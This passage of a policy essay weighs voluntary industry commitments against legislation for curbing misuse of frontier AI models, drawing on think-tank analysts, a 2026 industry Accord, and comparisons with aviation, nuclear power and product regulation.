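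The Cato Institute's support for self-regulation is qualified. In October, Cato policy analyst Juan Londoño called the Accord "in many ways a positive step" but warned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londoño, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Londoño had been much harsher in August about the administration's unpublished scheme for testing new models. Londoño objected that nobody except, allegedly, the companies knew what the government was evaluating and that the government would not publish the results, and asked how such a scheme could reassure anyone (quoted in Cato Institute, *Cato's Londoño*, 2026).

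Londoño also asked whether a developer would still be liable for damage if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model anyway. If approval protected the company from lawsuits, voluntary testing could leave it bearing less of the harm from misuse and weaken its reason to pay for safeguards. The objection to secrecy also applies to the Accord's audits, because the companies have not promised to publish them.

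In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make a more hopeful case based on the history of aviation and nuclear power, where industry groups have been key to improving safety. They argue that similar groups could draw on the expertise of AI companies. The comparison is useful, but it fits accidents better than misuse. An airline bears a large share of the harm from a crash, which destroys its property and frightens its customers, whereas an AI company can lose almost nothing when its customer defrauds a stranger. Aviation and nuclear power also have regulators who can ground a plane or shut down a reactor, and voluntary work may go better when everyone knows regulators have that power.

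### Is a promise better than waiting for a law?

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the 2023 voluntary commitments because officials and companies can create and refine such commitments much faster than legislation. In Congress, the alternative to them was often no law at all. According to Duball, legislators were at an impasse at the end of September 2026, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

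Londoño adds that a bad law can do lasting damage. In the Washington Examiner, Londoño urged the administration to avoid rigid rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understood its benefits.

Pascal draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and doesn't want governments to wait for perfect rules on AI. In an interview with Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert*, he described the "Collingridge dilemma", in which it always seems either too early to know how to regulate a technology or too late to do anything about it. He thinks governments waited too long with social media. He also thinks officials don't need a deep technical understanding, as long as they know what serves and protects people.

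The dates support both sides. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, three years after the first White House commitments. But the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images took effect less than a year after the Grok episode began. Legislators can move fast when they can see the victims and largely agree that the conduct is wrong. Fraud has many victims, but they are scattered, and few know whether AI was involved.

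Companies can also weaken a promise faster than a legislature can repeal a law. Voluntary commitments are therefore most useful as a stopgap for new dangers and less useful for dangers that will last for decades.

It is harder to say whether the stopgap delays a proper law. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. They seem to have helped in California and New York, which both adopted the idea of a published safety framework. At the federal level, they have led mainly to more commitments, and the wording has weakened. In 2023 the White House wrote that managing AI's risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The 2026 Accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time, and Trump promised on the day he signed it that the government would not limit AI's development.

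People who accept the need for a law still disagree about what it should say. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londoño argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. This would help against misuse only if the federal law were at least as strong as the state laws it replaced. Otherwise, a company that California now requires to follow its own published framework could go back to only promising to follow it.

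Londoño (2026) also warns, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, that the government's ability to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which endangers constitutionally protected expression. This worry is reasonable, given how abruptly the export controls on Fable 5 led Anthropic to shut out all its users in June 2026. But it is also a reason to write the rules into law, because a statute can limit officials as well as companies, while an informal understanding between a president and six companies leaves far more to the president's discretion.

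### Police or prevention?

The last disagreement is about who is responsible for stopping misuse. In September, Trump told reporters that the authorities would "nab" people who used frontier models for harm. He also gave a reason for leaving the models to their makers. Duball quotes him as saying that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex.

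There is a good case for this view, since the person who sends a fake invoice is more to blame than the company whose model wrote it. Societies treat many ordinary tools the same way. When a burglar uses a crowbar, the police arrest the burglar, and nobody expects the manufacturer to have screened its customers.

Pascal asks why governments should treat AI differently from other products, but they already regulate some products more strictly than crowbars. Carmakers have to fit brakes and seat belts, and in many countries a shop can't sell the ingredients for explosives without checking who is buying. How much a government requires of a seller depends on how bad the harm could be, whether the police could act in time, and how much it would cost the seller to prevent it. An AI model can be more like a crowbar or the ingredients for explosives, depending on what the customer wants from it.

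The argument for acting early is very strong for mass-casualty weapons, where punishment comes too late. It is also strong when police cannot reach the offender. A member of Iran's armed forces or a missile engineer in northern Yemen would be beyond the reach of American police, but the company that runs the model can close their accounts, even if they later find another way in.

Fraud is a less clear case. The police have long experience with scammers, most of whom want an income and would rather not go to prison, so the threat of punishment should deter at least some. But the police often need the AI company's help to find the offender, because only the company can see that thousands of fake profiles come from one customer. The Accord's signers promised to monitor what their models can do, which is different from watching for customers who misuse them. If the government means to rely on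 arrests, it has a strong reason to ask companies to watch for misuse too, with protection for customers' private conversations.

Pascal thinks this is not enough. He told NPR that reducing the harm will take "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that push developers to take risks. Duball noted that Trump's list of agencies for dealing with offenders left out the FTC, whose job includes overseeing the companies themselves.
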